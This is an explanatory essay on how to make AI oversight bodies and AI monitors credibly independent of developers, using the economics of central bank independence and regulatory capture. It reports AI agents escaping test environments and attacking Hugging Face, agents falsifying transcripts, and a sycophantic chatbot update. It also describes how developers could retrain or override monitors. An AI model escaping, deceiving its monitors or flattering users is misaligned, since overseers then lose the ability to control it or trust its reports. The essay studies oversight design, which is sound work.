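# What would make an AI oversight system credibly independent of its creators

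## What an AI oversight system is and whom it must be independent of

An AI oversight system checks the behavior of AI models and the companies that build them. It consists of an institution, any AI models it uses for checking, and the rules for how their findings affect decisions, such as whether a new product may go on sale. Sometimes a company sets one up for its own models, and sometimes a government does. Either way, whoever creates a monitor usually keeps the power to weaken it and will sometimes have a reason to, a problem much older than AI. This matters most to outsiders, such as customers and the public, who cannot inspect the models themselves and have to rely on the monitor's findings.

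In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT even though some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users and agree with them, so the expert testers had no failed test to support their concern. Within days it was clear that the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it and later wrote that the launch had been "the wrong call".

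The testers were employees, and OpenAI had the authority to decide how much weight to give their impressions against the good metrics. It later promised to block launches on qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good. Suppose the warning had come from an AI model whose job was to test the update, and that the release was worth billions. The developer, the company that builds the AI under oversight, could override the warning by ignoring it or cancelling its effect. It could also retrain the testing model until such warnings stopped, cut its computing budget, or replace it with a more lenient one. Retraining would be harder to notice than an open override because the next release would draw no warning.

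More recent warnings concern more serious problems than flattery. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is hard to say whether better monitoring would have stopped them. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies doubt that anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. Some fear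 that executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it has new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether these replies are sincere.

### Three objects called monitors

The word "monitor" can mean an organisation or a piece of software, and mixing up the two causes much confusion. An *oversight body* is a public or private organisation, such as a national testing institute or an audit firm, that runs the checking and answers for its findings. It has staff, a budget and an appointed head. An *AI monitor* is an AI model that checks the outputs, actions or properties of other AI models. For example, it might read each command that a coding agent is about to run and stop those that look like an attempt to leave the test environment. An AI monitor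 has no salary or legal standing, but somebody controls its training, its instructions and the material it receives, all of which affect its verdicts.

A body that relies on an AI monitor combines the two, and most serious oversight will probably take this form because there is already too much material for people to read. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that their data included about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had exchanged. The investigators had to hand much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". METR took no payment from OpenAI,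 but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free AI model use, with unusually high usage limits. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR judged that no important redaction had gone unmentioned. Whether this investigation was independent therefore depends on both METR and the software that did much of its reading.

### Who could capture them

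A monitor is *captured* when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of those in power, instead of its mandate. A restaurant inspector who stops noticing mice in a large chain's kitchens because they hope for a job there is captured, even if the chain has paid them nothing. Four parties could capture an AI oversight system in a similar way.

| Possible captor | Hold over an oversight body | Hold over an AI monitor |
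|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fees, access to models and documents, future jobs for staff | Its instructions and alarm threshold, if the developer runs it; the evidence it sees in any case |
| Government | Appointments, budget, legal mandate | Orders to change what it flags |
| Supplier of the monitoring model | Price, and the threat of withdrawing the service | Unannounced updates; leniency towards the supplier's own products |
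| Funders | Renewal of grants | Which risks it has tests for at all |

A body that relies on an AI monitor has the weaknesses in both columns.

Protecting an oversight body from one party's influence often makes it dependent on another. A body that takes nothing from developers still needs money. If the government provides it, the government can threaten to cut the budget when it wants its national champion to release a model on schedule. Private donors would free the body from the government, but it would then have to interest them in its work, and they may care much more about engineered pandemics than about wrongly refused welfare claims. The body may also depend on others for technology. Because it cannot afford to train a strong model, a body that will not check a developer with that developer's own model will probably have to rent one from a competitor, which has a stake in the result.

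Refusing money did not make METR fully independent, because it still needed OpenAI to give it access. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. During the investigation, it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for the admission.

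An oversight system can be influenced without an identifiable captor. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of ideological capture as well as capture by industry in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Qualified evaluators are few, many of them move in the same circles as developers' staff, and they tend to share a view of which AI risks matter. The AI models under oversight can also mislead a monitor. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Such deception is a different problem from capture, because a deceived monitor still serves its mandate, though badly.

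### Independence on paper and in practice

*Legal independence* (or de jure independence) is independence as written in statutes, charters and contracts, much as the rules of football give the referee the final word on penalties. *Actual independence* (de facto independence) is the freedom from outside influence that a body shows in practice, such as a referee's willingness to award a penalty against the home side in the last minute, in front of its supporters. A monitor with a strong charter can still be timid, and some bodies with almost no formal protection act quite freely because nobody dares to interfere with them.

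An arrangement is *credible* if outsiders can believe in it because its creator would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. A house buyer can make a credible promise to complete the purchase by putting down a large non-refundable deposit, but not merely by saying how much they love the house, even if they mean it. Similarly, a developer's statement that it will never interfere with its monitor is not credible on its own.

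*Accountability* is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can correct them or impose consequences. A tennis club's treasurer is accountable if she must present the accounts to a yearly meeting that can vote her out. Accountability is in tension with independence, because a treasurer whom nobody could remove would be free from all pressure, including the pressure to keep honest books.

### A free monitor can be wrong

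Independence is also easily confused with competence. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, lists independence, resources, competence and access to evidence as separate characteristics of an auditor. It uses independence to mean the absence of conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when a company picks or pays its own auditor. In the ChatGPT case, the users in the trial had the least reason to please OpenAI, but they liked the flawed version, and the people who noticed that something was off were paid by OpenAI.

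Some made-up numbers show why both qualities matter. Say that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A free and competent monitor clears 90% of the safe models and mistakenly clears 20% of the dangerous ones. It thus clears 72 safe models and 4 dangerous ones, and the chance that a model with its approval is dangerous falls from 20% to about 5%. A captured monitor that clears everything is right 80 times in 100, which is not much worse than the competent monitor's 88. Yet its approval is worthless, because the chance of danger after approval is still 20%. The same is true of a monitor that is entirely free and decides by tossing a coin. (A *warning* from a captured monitor is another matter. It had every reason to keep quiet, so people should probably listen.)

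Neutrality is different from independence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a neutral evaluator as one with no preferred finding and no interest in a particular outcome. They allow evaluators to have values and opinions about AI, as long as these do not settle the result in advance. A body whose staff are all convinced that AI will end in catastrophe, or all convinced that it won't, could be independent of every party in the table and still not be neutral.

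### Who checks frontier AI at the end of 2026

Most checking of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, happens inside the companies that build it, through automated tests, expert testers and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, like those OpenAI described after the ChatGPT episode. Outside evaluators mostly come by invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations in partnership with the developers of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to embed evaluators in their offices. Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the United States has its own testing centre. But a body that can test a model may have no power to stop it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance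 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that almost no evaluation body in these jurisdictions, which host no frontier developer, has the power to act on its findings. Of the twenty, only the European Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Six American companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Kalkar and colleagues fear that a system built along these lines could look formally independent while evaluators work largely on developers' terms, which seems a reasonable fear given this evidence.

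### Central banks, regulators, courts and auditors

AI oversight is only a few years old, so most of the evidence about what protects a monitor has to come from older institutions. Central banks, courts, regulators and auditors are especially useful examples because each is tempted to favor a party it should be independent of. A government facing an election wants its central bank to keep interest rates low, much as a developer preparing a launch wants a clean report. Courts must sometimes rule against the state that appoints and pays their judges, and a public AI institute is in a similar position when its findings embarrass its own government. Regulators depend on the industry for information they can't get elsewhere. Auditors check the accounts of the companies that pay them, which is the closest match to the arrangement AI developers are now entering. Economists and political scientists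 have studied these institutions for decades and have counted, for example, how often governments replace the heads of central banks. Nobody can yet collect comparable data for AI oversight.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rely on the comparison with auditors in particular. By an audit they mean a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Their argument is that a developer judging its own safety has a conflict of interest, which shows itself as pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so as to meet a deadline. Outsiders could separate the judgement from the commercial motive, provided that they are free from commercial and political influence alike. (Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo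 Research, so they are not disinterested. The argument does not depend on who makes it.)

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in older industries, including aviation safety, the cybersecurity of nuclear plants and the accounts of public companies. Public bodies tended to take a larger part in auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. The researchers say they did not measure whether the audits worked or establish what caused this pattern. AI is also harder to oversee in some ways. Inflation figures come out every month and accountants have agreed rules, but methods for evaluating AI are still immature. AI systems can also change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

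The comparison fails most seriously when the monitor is itself an AI model, because a model can be copied, tested and edited. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok so that it would ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). One person had changed in a single step what Grok would conclude from the evidence, and an AI monitor takes instructions in much the same way. A government that dislikes how a sitting judge rules has to persuade, threaten or remove her, all of which takes time and tends to leave traces.

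The same property can also support independence, because outsiders who hold a copy of an AI monitor can run it on thousands of invented cases, including cases in which its supplier's own product is at fault, and repeat the tests after every update. Nobody can test a human overseer, such as the governor of a central bank, in this way. Copying also has a drawback, because ten oversight bodies that run the same model share its blind spots, while ten human auditors might not share theirs. Whether editing or testing matters more will depend largely on who is allowed to inspect the system. xAI reversed the change to Grok after users pointed it out, which they could do because the company publishes those instructions.

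## Why delegating a decision can make a promise believable

A developer that can retrain its monitor may sincerely promise never to do so. But the promise is easy to keep when the developer makes it, and much harder once a product is ready for release and the monitor objects. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. A plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer their best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though they have learned nothing new and their goals haven't changed.

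Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used houses on a flood plain to illustrate the problem. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once people live on the plain, protecting them is better than leaving them to the floods. People expect this, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but if a government cancelled patents for that reason, people would soon invent much less.

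The policymakers in these examples are not "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it, or short-sighted. They choose after the houses are built, when their choice can no longer affect whether people build. People's expectations about that choice did affect whether they built, but policymakers have no reason to count an effect that lies in the past. A law against building on the plain would work because it removes the later choice.

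### How good intentions produce inflation

Governments face the same temptation with inflation, where the argument can be made exact. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981), which became a famous journal article in 1983, uses a model of inflation and unemployment. The argument is slightly simpler with output in place of unemployment.

Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheap, firms hire more people, and output rises above its normal level. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected, and y the percentage by which output exceeds normal, so that y = π − πᵉ. The government dislikes inflation, but it would like output to be k percent above normal. (Barro and Gordon's reason is that taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below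 the efficient level.) It tries to minimise

Loss = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

where λ is the importance it gives to output relative to inflation.

Suppose that λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and that the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps its word, output is normal and the loss is 4. If it allows inflation of 1.33% instead, output rises by the same amount and the loss falls to 2.67, so it breaks its promise. But the public can work this out too, so it will expect 1.33%. The government's best choice is then 1.78%, and expected and actual inflation keep rising in this way until they reach 2%, or λk in general, where a little more inflation would do as much harm as the extra output would do good. Inflation of 2% no longer surprises anyone, so output is back at its normal level and the loss is 6, compared with 4 if the public had believed the promise and the government had kept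 it.

A government that could not change its mind would better achieve its own goals. Kydland and Prescott therefore suggested that Congress write simple rules for monetary policy and that any change to them take effect only after two years, so that it would not take anyone by surprise.

### A central banker with different tastes

Fixed rules handle unforeseen events badly. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed handing the decision to a person who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the central banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same reasoning gives average inflation of 0.4%. People expect low inflation because they know what the banker wants, so the banker need not promise anything.

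The drawback of this arrangement is that output falls further after a shock. Suppose an oil crisis would cut output by 3% if inflation held steady. A government with λ = 0.5 would reduce the loss by letting inflation rise by a fraction λ/(1+λ) of the shock, which is 0.33. Inflation would rise by one point and output would fall by 2%. For the strict banker the fraction is only 0.09, so inflation would hardly move and output would fall by 2.7%.

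The table compares three decision-makers, using society's own λ of 0.5 to measure the loss and assuming shocks with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Who decides | λ | Average inflation | Extra inflation per point of shock | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 0.5 | 2% | 0.33 | 6.67 |
| A strict central banker | 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.09 | 4.92 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 5.00 |

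The fanatic does slightly worse than the strict banker, which fits Rogoff's result that the ideal delegate gives inflation a "large, but finite" weight. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* describes a solution with a lower loss, at least when slumps do not persist from one period to the next. The government appoints a banker with ordinary preferences and sets a target below the inflation rate it wants. With the numbers above, a banker with λ = 0.5 and a target of −2% would deliver zero inflation on average and still respond fully to the oil crisis, for a loss of 4.67.

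Designers of AI oversight can similarly choose between appointing an evaluator who is much more cautious than the public and giving an evaluator with ordinary caution a stricter pass mark. The very cautious evaluator is more likely to refuse approval in an emergency, for example when a new model could help fix a security hole that criminals are already using.

### McCallum's objection

All of this assumes that the government leaves its central banker alone. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, pointed out that the government has the same motive for breaking a promise to leave the bank alone as for breaking its original promise. A government that cannot resist surprise inflation is unlikely to resist overruling a bank that tries to prevent it. McCallum writes that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the motive rather than remove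 it. Rogoff, in the 1986 conference paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, reports a blunt version of this criticism, in which the central bank is a "mere veil" and the government overrules it as soon as they truly disagree.

McCallum also doubted that the temptation is as strong as it is in the models. A central bank can foresee the result of chasing extra output and decline to do it, while still responding to recessions. Perhaps some developers would likewise keep their word without being forced to, but outsiders would still have to know which ones.

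One reply to McCallum is that taking power back is slow. In the United States it involves committee hearings and debate. Rogoff argues that a charter that Congress can revoke is still useful if revoking it takes time. Surprise inflation raises output only briefly, so the temptation may pass before Congress can act. But Rogoff also admits that if every legislator wanted to reverse the bank's decision, nobody would use their right to stall.

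The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many parties must agree and whether they want different things. Political scientists call a party whose consent is necessary for a change a *veto player*. Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The limits of delegation*, found that several veto players can make a government's promises more credible, though this depends partly on who controls the agenda and whether the government has delegated the decision to an independent agency. Two veto players who want the same release, or two from the same political party who want the same interest rate cut, may provide no more protection than one.

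A promise is also more believable when people can see it being broken. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. In monetary policy, a government that openly overrules its central bank also partly defeats its own purpose, because people expect inflation at once and are no longer surprised by it.

These replies do not fully answer the objection. If a government can make it slow and expensive to overrule a central bank, it could use the same method to fix inflation at zero and do without the bank. Perino (2008) answers this in *How Delegation Improves Commitment* with a model in which a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project, such as developing a new technology. Once the work is done, the government would rather not pay. It can write its promise into law at a cost, and repealing the law would cost the same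 amount again, so it keeps the promise only if paying the firm costs no more than repeal. Perino assumes that a law handing the decision to an official is exactly as hard to repeal as a law fixing the payment.

When the government knows in advance what the project will be worth, delegation adds nothing and McCallum is right. When the value is uncertain, a fixed payment is too high for bad projects, whereas an official can look at the project and pay less. This makes a binding law more useful to the government, so it is willing to spend more on making the law hard to repeal, although delegation does not itself make repeal harder in this model.

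AI oversight looks much more like the uncertain case. Nobody can specify today which test results should stop a model that a developer will build in two years. A fixed rule would therefore work poorly, and a monitor that can exercise judgement is worth protecting.

A government could also keep its word to protect its reputation. In later work, Barro and Gordon found that the fear of losing credibility can enforce some rules, though generally not the ideal one. The results fall between those of full discretion and those of the ideal rule. Rogoff considers reputation fragile because it depends on what the public happens to believe, but he finds it plausible that even a constitution ultimately depends on reputation.

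Reputation and formal protection can get in each other's way. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, agrees with McCallum that delegation solves nothing when a government can freely undo it. Making it costly to replace the central banker improves bad outcomes in Jensen's model, but makes the best policy harder to sustain. The likely reason is that a government with a tolerable fallback has less to lose by ruining its good name. (Whether central bank laws lower inflation in practice is a separate dispute, in which the Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* takes the sceptical side.)

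### A developer that promises to stop

Suppose a developer announces that it will hold back any model its monitor objects to. Safety-minded engineers join the company, hospitals sign contracts, and legislators decide that a new law can wait. Then the monitor objects to a model that is ready for release. Like the house builders on the flood plain, the engineers and hospitals have already acted. The developer has received most of the benefits of its promise and now faces only the cost of keeping it.

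This promise is credible only if the developer would lose more by overriding than it would gain. That must hold for the flagship model as well as for minor updates, because the promise matters most when the danger is serious and an early release is most valuable.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fixing the problem would delay a release by eight weeks and that each week costs the developer $50 million. Overriding the monitor then gains the developer $400 million, after allowing for any accident costs it expects to bear itself. If its contract with the oversight body sets a $20 million penalty for overriding, the developer will pay it and release the model. A penalty of that size deters an override only when the delay would be shorter than about three days.

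If the penalty were instead a $1 billion fine that the developer had a one-half chance of paying, the expected cost would be $500 million, and a developer that cares about its average result would wait. But it would do better to override if the fix took eleven weeks or if the chance of paying fell below 40%. If the developer were growing so fast that each week's delay cost $150 million, eight weeks would cost $1.2 billion, and even a certain fine would not stop it from overriding. A fine that rose with the developer's revenue would remain a deterrent for longer as the developer grew.

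The chance of a fine depends heavily on how the developer overrides its monitor. Ignoring a written objection leaves a record. If the developer instead retrains the monitor so that no objection appears, the chance of a fine may be only 10%, and the expected cost drops to $100 million. A large fine for open overrides could therefore push developers towards hidden ones.

It also depends on whether the government wants to collect the fine. A government eager for its national champion to succeed may decide not to, and McCallum's objection then applies to the government's promise instead of the developer's. This is a realistic worry. A 2023 order in the United States required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but the requirement disappeared after a change of administration, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes.

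A developer could also satisfy the condition without using money, by giving an outside party a veto over releases so that an override requires its consent. The veto is only as strong as that party's ability to withstand pressure from staff and investors. OpenAI's board is a discouraging precedent, since it dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 and had him back within days.

### Why anyone would want to be bound

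Kydland and Prescott give the example of workers who control a government and could seize capitalists' wealth. The workers may prefer a constitution that forbids this, because people save more when they expect to keep their savings, and the extra investment raises wages. People in power gain from limiting their power when other people's response is worth more to them than the freedom they give up.

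A developer has a selfish reason to bind itself only if others, such as hospitals, recruits or legislators, would treat it differently once they could believe its promises. Competition makes the decision harder, because a developer that stops alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and the public may be no safer.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to specific levels of model capability and, as most readers understood it, committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. It dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions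 to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The allusion is to Odysseus, whose sailors bound him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because the sailors refused to untie him when he begged, whereas Anthropic had the power to release itself from its commitment.

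Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was also less binding than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the policy always had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any rival about to reach one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Rogoff had warned of this trade-off in monetary rules, where a law without exceptions is too rigid but a vague exception invites abuse.

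Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The change concerned them at first, but they came to see it more favourably, partly because the company kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, and partly because they think being honest is better than keeping a commitment nobody will follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical of the company but also prefers that it break a commitment openly rather than silently.

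It is hard to say whether this was strictly time inconsistency. A time-inconsistent promise fails even when nobody has learned anything new, and Anthropic pointed to things it had learned since 2023. But a company that had given in to temptation could offer the same reasons, and customers have no way to tell which happened. Anthropic also remains free to revise the document. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

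Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy, which is that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Stronger deterrents against overriding a warning don't fix this, because the developer never has to override a warning that it doesn't issue. Someone other than the party that bears the consequences has to declare that the threshold has been crossed.

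*The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards unless someone outside enforces them. If this is right, a developer that wants to keep its promises should welcome a law that also binds its rivals, because it could then stop development without falling behind.

A government can bind companies more easily than it can bind itself, because no higher authority will enforce its promises. A government that hosts leading developers might still want to bind itself, to reassure other countries that it will not misuse the developers' models or to protect its safety rules from the party that wins the next election. Gilardi (2007) compared central banks and regulatory agencies in Western Europe and found a pattern that casts doubt on the usual explanations for their independence, including credibility and the wish to constrain future majorities. These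 motives may therefore be weaker in practice than in theory.

### Where inflation is a poor guide

Surprise inflation stops working once people see it coming, which gives central banks some natural protection. But a developer can profit from openly overriding its AI monitor, because a model released over the monitor's public objection can still sell well. Publicity alone will therefore protect an AI monitor less than it protects a central bank, unless customers or regulators react to it.

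Central banks also have a target that people can agree on and check. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) proposes that Congress choose a price index and tell the US Federal Reserve to keep it roughly constant. AI safety has no comparable target. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, but passing these tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. With evidence this unclear, a developer that wants to override its monitor can usually find a defensible reason.

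The worst outcomes of AI may also be rare, which makes it hard for a monitor to earn a reputation. The public learns within a few years whether a central banker is tough on inflation. But if a captured monitor approves ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens and its record looks as good as an honest monitor's. A fine after a catastrophe would also do little good, because the damage may far exceed what the developer could pay. Penalties therefore have to apply to the override itself, whether or not harm follows.

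Monetary policy has slow feedback too. McCallum estimates that the benefits of easing it begin within two or three months, while the inflation follows after one or two years, and argues that impatient politicians should therefore not control it. A new AI model brings in revenue from the first day. Any harm may come years later or not at all, and nobody knows how long to wait before concluding that the monitor was right to approve the model.

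Developers also replace AI models much more often than governments replace central banks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will not help it trample on other countries. Even if it could guarantee this for one system, that system might help develop a successor without the same restriction. Making restrictions persist across generations would be harder still, and the same technology could equally lock in bad principles. A promise about an AI monitor has the same problem whenever the monitor's supplier replaces the underlying model.

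## How monitors are captured

A developer that faces a large fine for overriding its monitor can avoid the fine by making sure the monitor never objects. Regulated industries found similar ways around oversight long before AI. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit.

Trucking was one of his examples. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and they helped shape the rules for trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so could not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Across the country, weight limits were looser in states where farmers, who also had political influence, owned many trucks.

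Industries can get away with this in a democracy because a few firms each have a lot at stake, while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else. Stigler thought informed voters would reject the oil import quotas of his day in a direct vote. The quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but hardly anyone found it worthwhile to follow the issue. AI developers are also few and have billions at stake, so they have the same advantage over the public.

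### A deal between the monitor and the monitored

Stigler's theory explains why an industry wants a friendly regulator better than it explains how the industry gets one. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) explains much of the how. In its model, a principal hires a monitor to find out something about an agent. A restaurant owner might have a maître d' supervise a waiter, or a government might have a department supervise a defence contractor. If nobody can make secret payments, the principal can pay the monitor a fixed wage, and the monitor has no reason to lie.

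In Tirole's example, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output, and the factory owner cuts the worker's pay for every faulty piece the engineer reports. The engineer and the worker do better if the engineer reports few faults and they share the pay the worker keeps. The owner has no other sign of quality, so the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner should not have hired an engineer. Tirole points out that this is an extreme case. An owner who could also see how many purchases customers returned could tie the engineer's pay to the number of returns.

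Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal article 1991). A monopoly knows whether its costs are low, but Congress doesn't. Congress has to pay enough to keep a high-cost firm in business, so a low-cost firm can pocket the difference. Sometimes the regulatory agency finds proof that costs are low, which it can show to Congress or hide but cannot forge. The firm loses its extra profit if the agency shows the proof, so it will spend up to that amount to keep the agency silent.

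Let S be the agent's stake, meaning what it would lose from disclosure. Let k be the value to the monitor of each dollar that the agent spends on favours, and R the extra reward that the monitor gets for reporting. The most that the agent can offer is worth kS to the monitor, so the monitor reports honestly if

R ≥ kS

Usually k is well below 1. The two sides have to hide the favours and may go to prison for them, and most officials would rather have $200 than a $200 dinner. (Laffont and Tirole write k as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the extra cost of getting a dollar's worth of benefit to the agency.)

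Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw that would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales, and the evaluator values each dollar the developer spends on side payments at 5 cents. A reward of $5 million is enough to secure an honest report, because even $100 million in side payments would be worth $5 million to the evaluator. If the reward were only $3 million, the developer could spend $80 million on favours worth $4 million to the evaluator, and both would gain from keeping quiet.

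Penalties for overriding a monitor make the monitor more valuable to capture. If a developer can ignore objections without penalty, it has no reason to corrupt the monitor. In the earlier example, an eight-week delay costs $400 million and the expected fine is $500 million, so the developer obeys objections. Each objection then costs it $400 million, and the monitor's reward has to rise to $20 million. An oversight body that gains power over releases therefore needs better protection than one that only gives advice.

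### Making the deal unprofitable

The condition allows three remedies, each with a cost.

The most direct way to prevent capture is to raise the monitor's reward for reporting problems. Laffont and Tirole count this reward as a loss to society because taxpayers have to fund it. A more serious problem for AI is that an evaluator usually has test results that experts can interpret in several ways, rather than the proof that the agency has in Laffont and Tirole's model. An evaluator that earned $5 million for every alarm would be tempted to raise false ones.

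Rewards for catching violations can also discourage good monitoring. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models auditors who choose whether to invest in good tests and AI companies that see this choice before deciding how careful to be. Companies that face a good auditor may behave safely, which leaves the auditor with no violations to catch and no income to pay for the tests. The paper proposes paying auditors unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. This works only if the government can discover such misses on its own.

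Laffont and Tirole emphasise shrinking the stake as a remedy. If Congress reimburses the firm's costs instead of paying a fixed price, a low-cost firm gains little by pretending to be a high-cost one, so it has less reason to buy the agency's silence. The firm also has less reason to cut its costs, so Congress accepts some waste to get honest reports. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group of customers first. If a bad finding at that stage cost the developer $20 million instead of $100 million, the necessary reward would fall to $1 million. But most customers would get the model later, even when it is safe.

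The remaining option is to make side payments harder. If favours were worth 1 cent on the dollar instead of 5, a $1 million reward would again be enough. This is difficult because most favours aren't cash. Laffont and Tirole mention friendships, later jobs in industry, campaign donations to politicians who influence the agency, and firms holding back public criticism of the agency. The Pentagon's rules at the time allowed gifts that were part of a "customary exchange of social amenities" between friends. An audit firm may care most about repeat business, which no gift register will record.

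Tirole adds that long relationships help such deals last, which may be one reason organisations use outside consultants and some governments move civil servants around. Having evaluators work inside a developer's offices for months carries the same risk, though they will probably learn more than visitors would.

Laffont and Tirole found that lobbies on opposite sides can make matters worse instead of cancelling each other out. In their model, environmentalists want a regulated firm to produce less, and it produces less when Congress doesn't know its costs. They therefore pay the agency to hide proof that costs are high, while the firm pays it to hide proof that costs are low. This result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down. Similarly, a developer's rival might want an evaluator to hide evidence that a model is safe, so an honest evaluator needs protection when it clears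 a model as well as when it objects.

The theory fits organisations and their staff much better than it fits software. An AI monitor has no use for money, so any reward has to go to whoever controls the monitor. A developer that can retrain its own monitor doesn't need to pay anyone.

### Splitting the work between two bodies

Dividing the checking among several monitors can also weaken side deals. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that giving regulators different tasks can act as a commitment against capture, even if none of them is especially honest.

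With two bodies, neither knows exactly what its silence is worth to the developer. Suppose hiding a flaw saves the developer $100 million if the other body has found nothing, but only $30 million if the other body has found a problem that will delay the release anyway. A body that wants to be certain of a deal can ask for at most $30 million in favours. At 5 cents on the dollar, these are worth $1.5 million to the body, so a reward of that size is enough to make it report the flaw. A single body that knows everything would need $5 million. Laffont and Martimort's result depends on the regulators asking only for what the developer is certain to accept. A body that gambles on a larger demand may need a larger reward.

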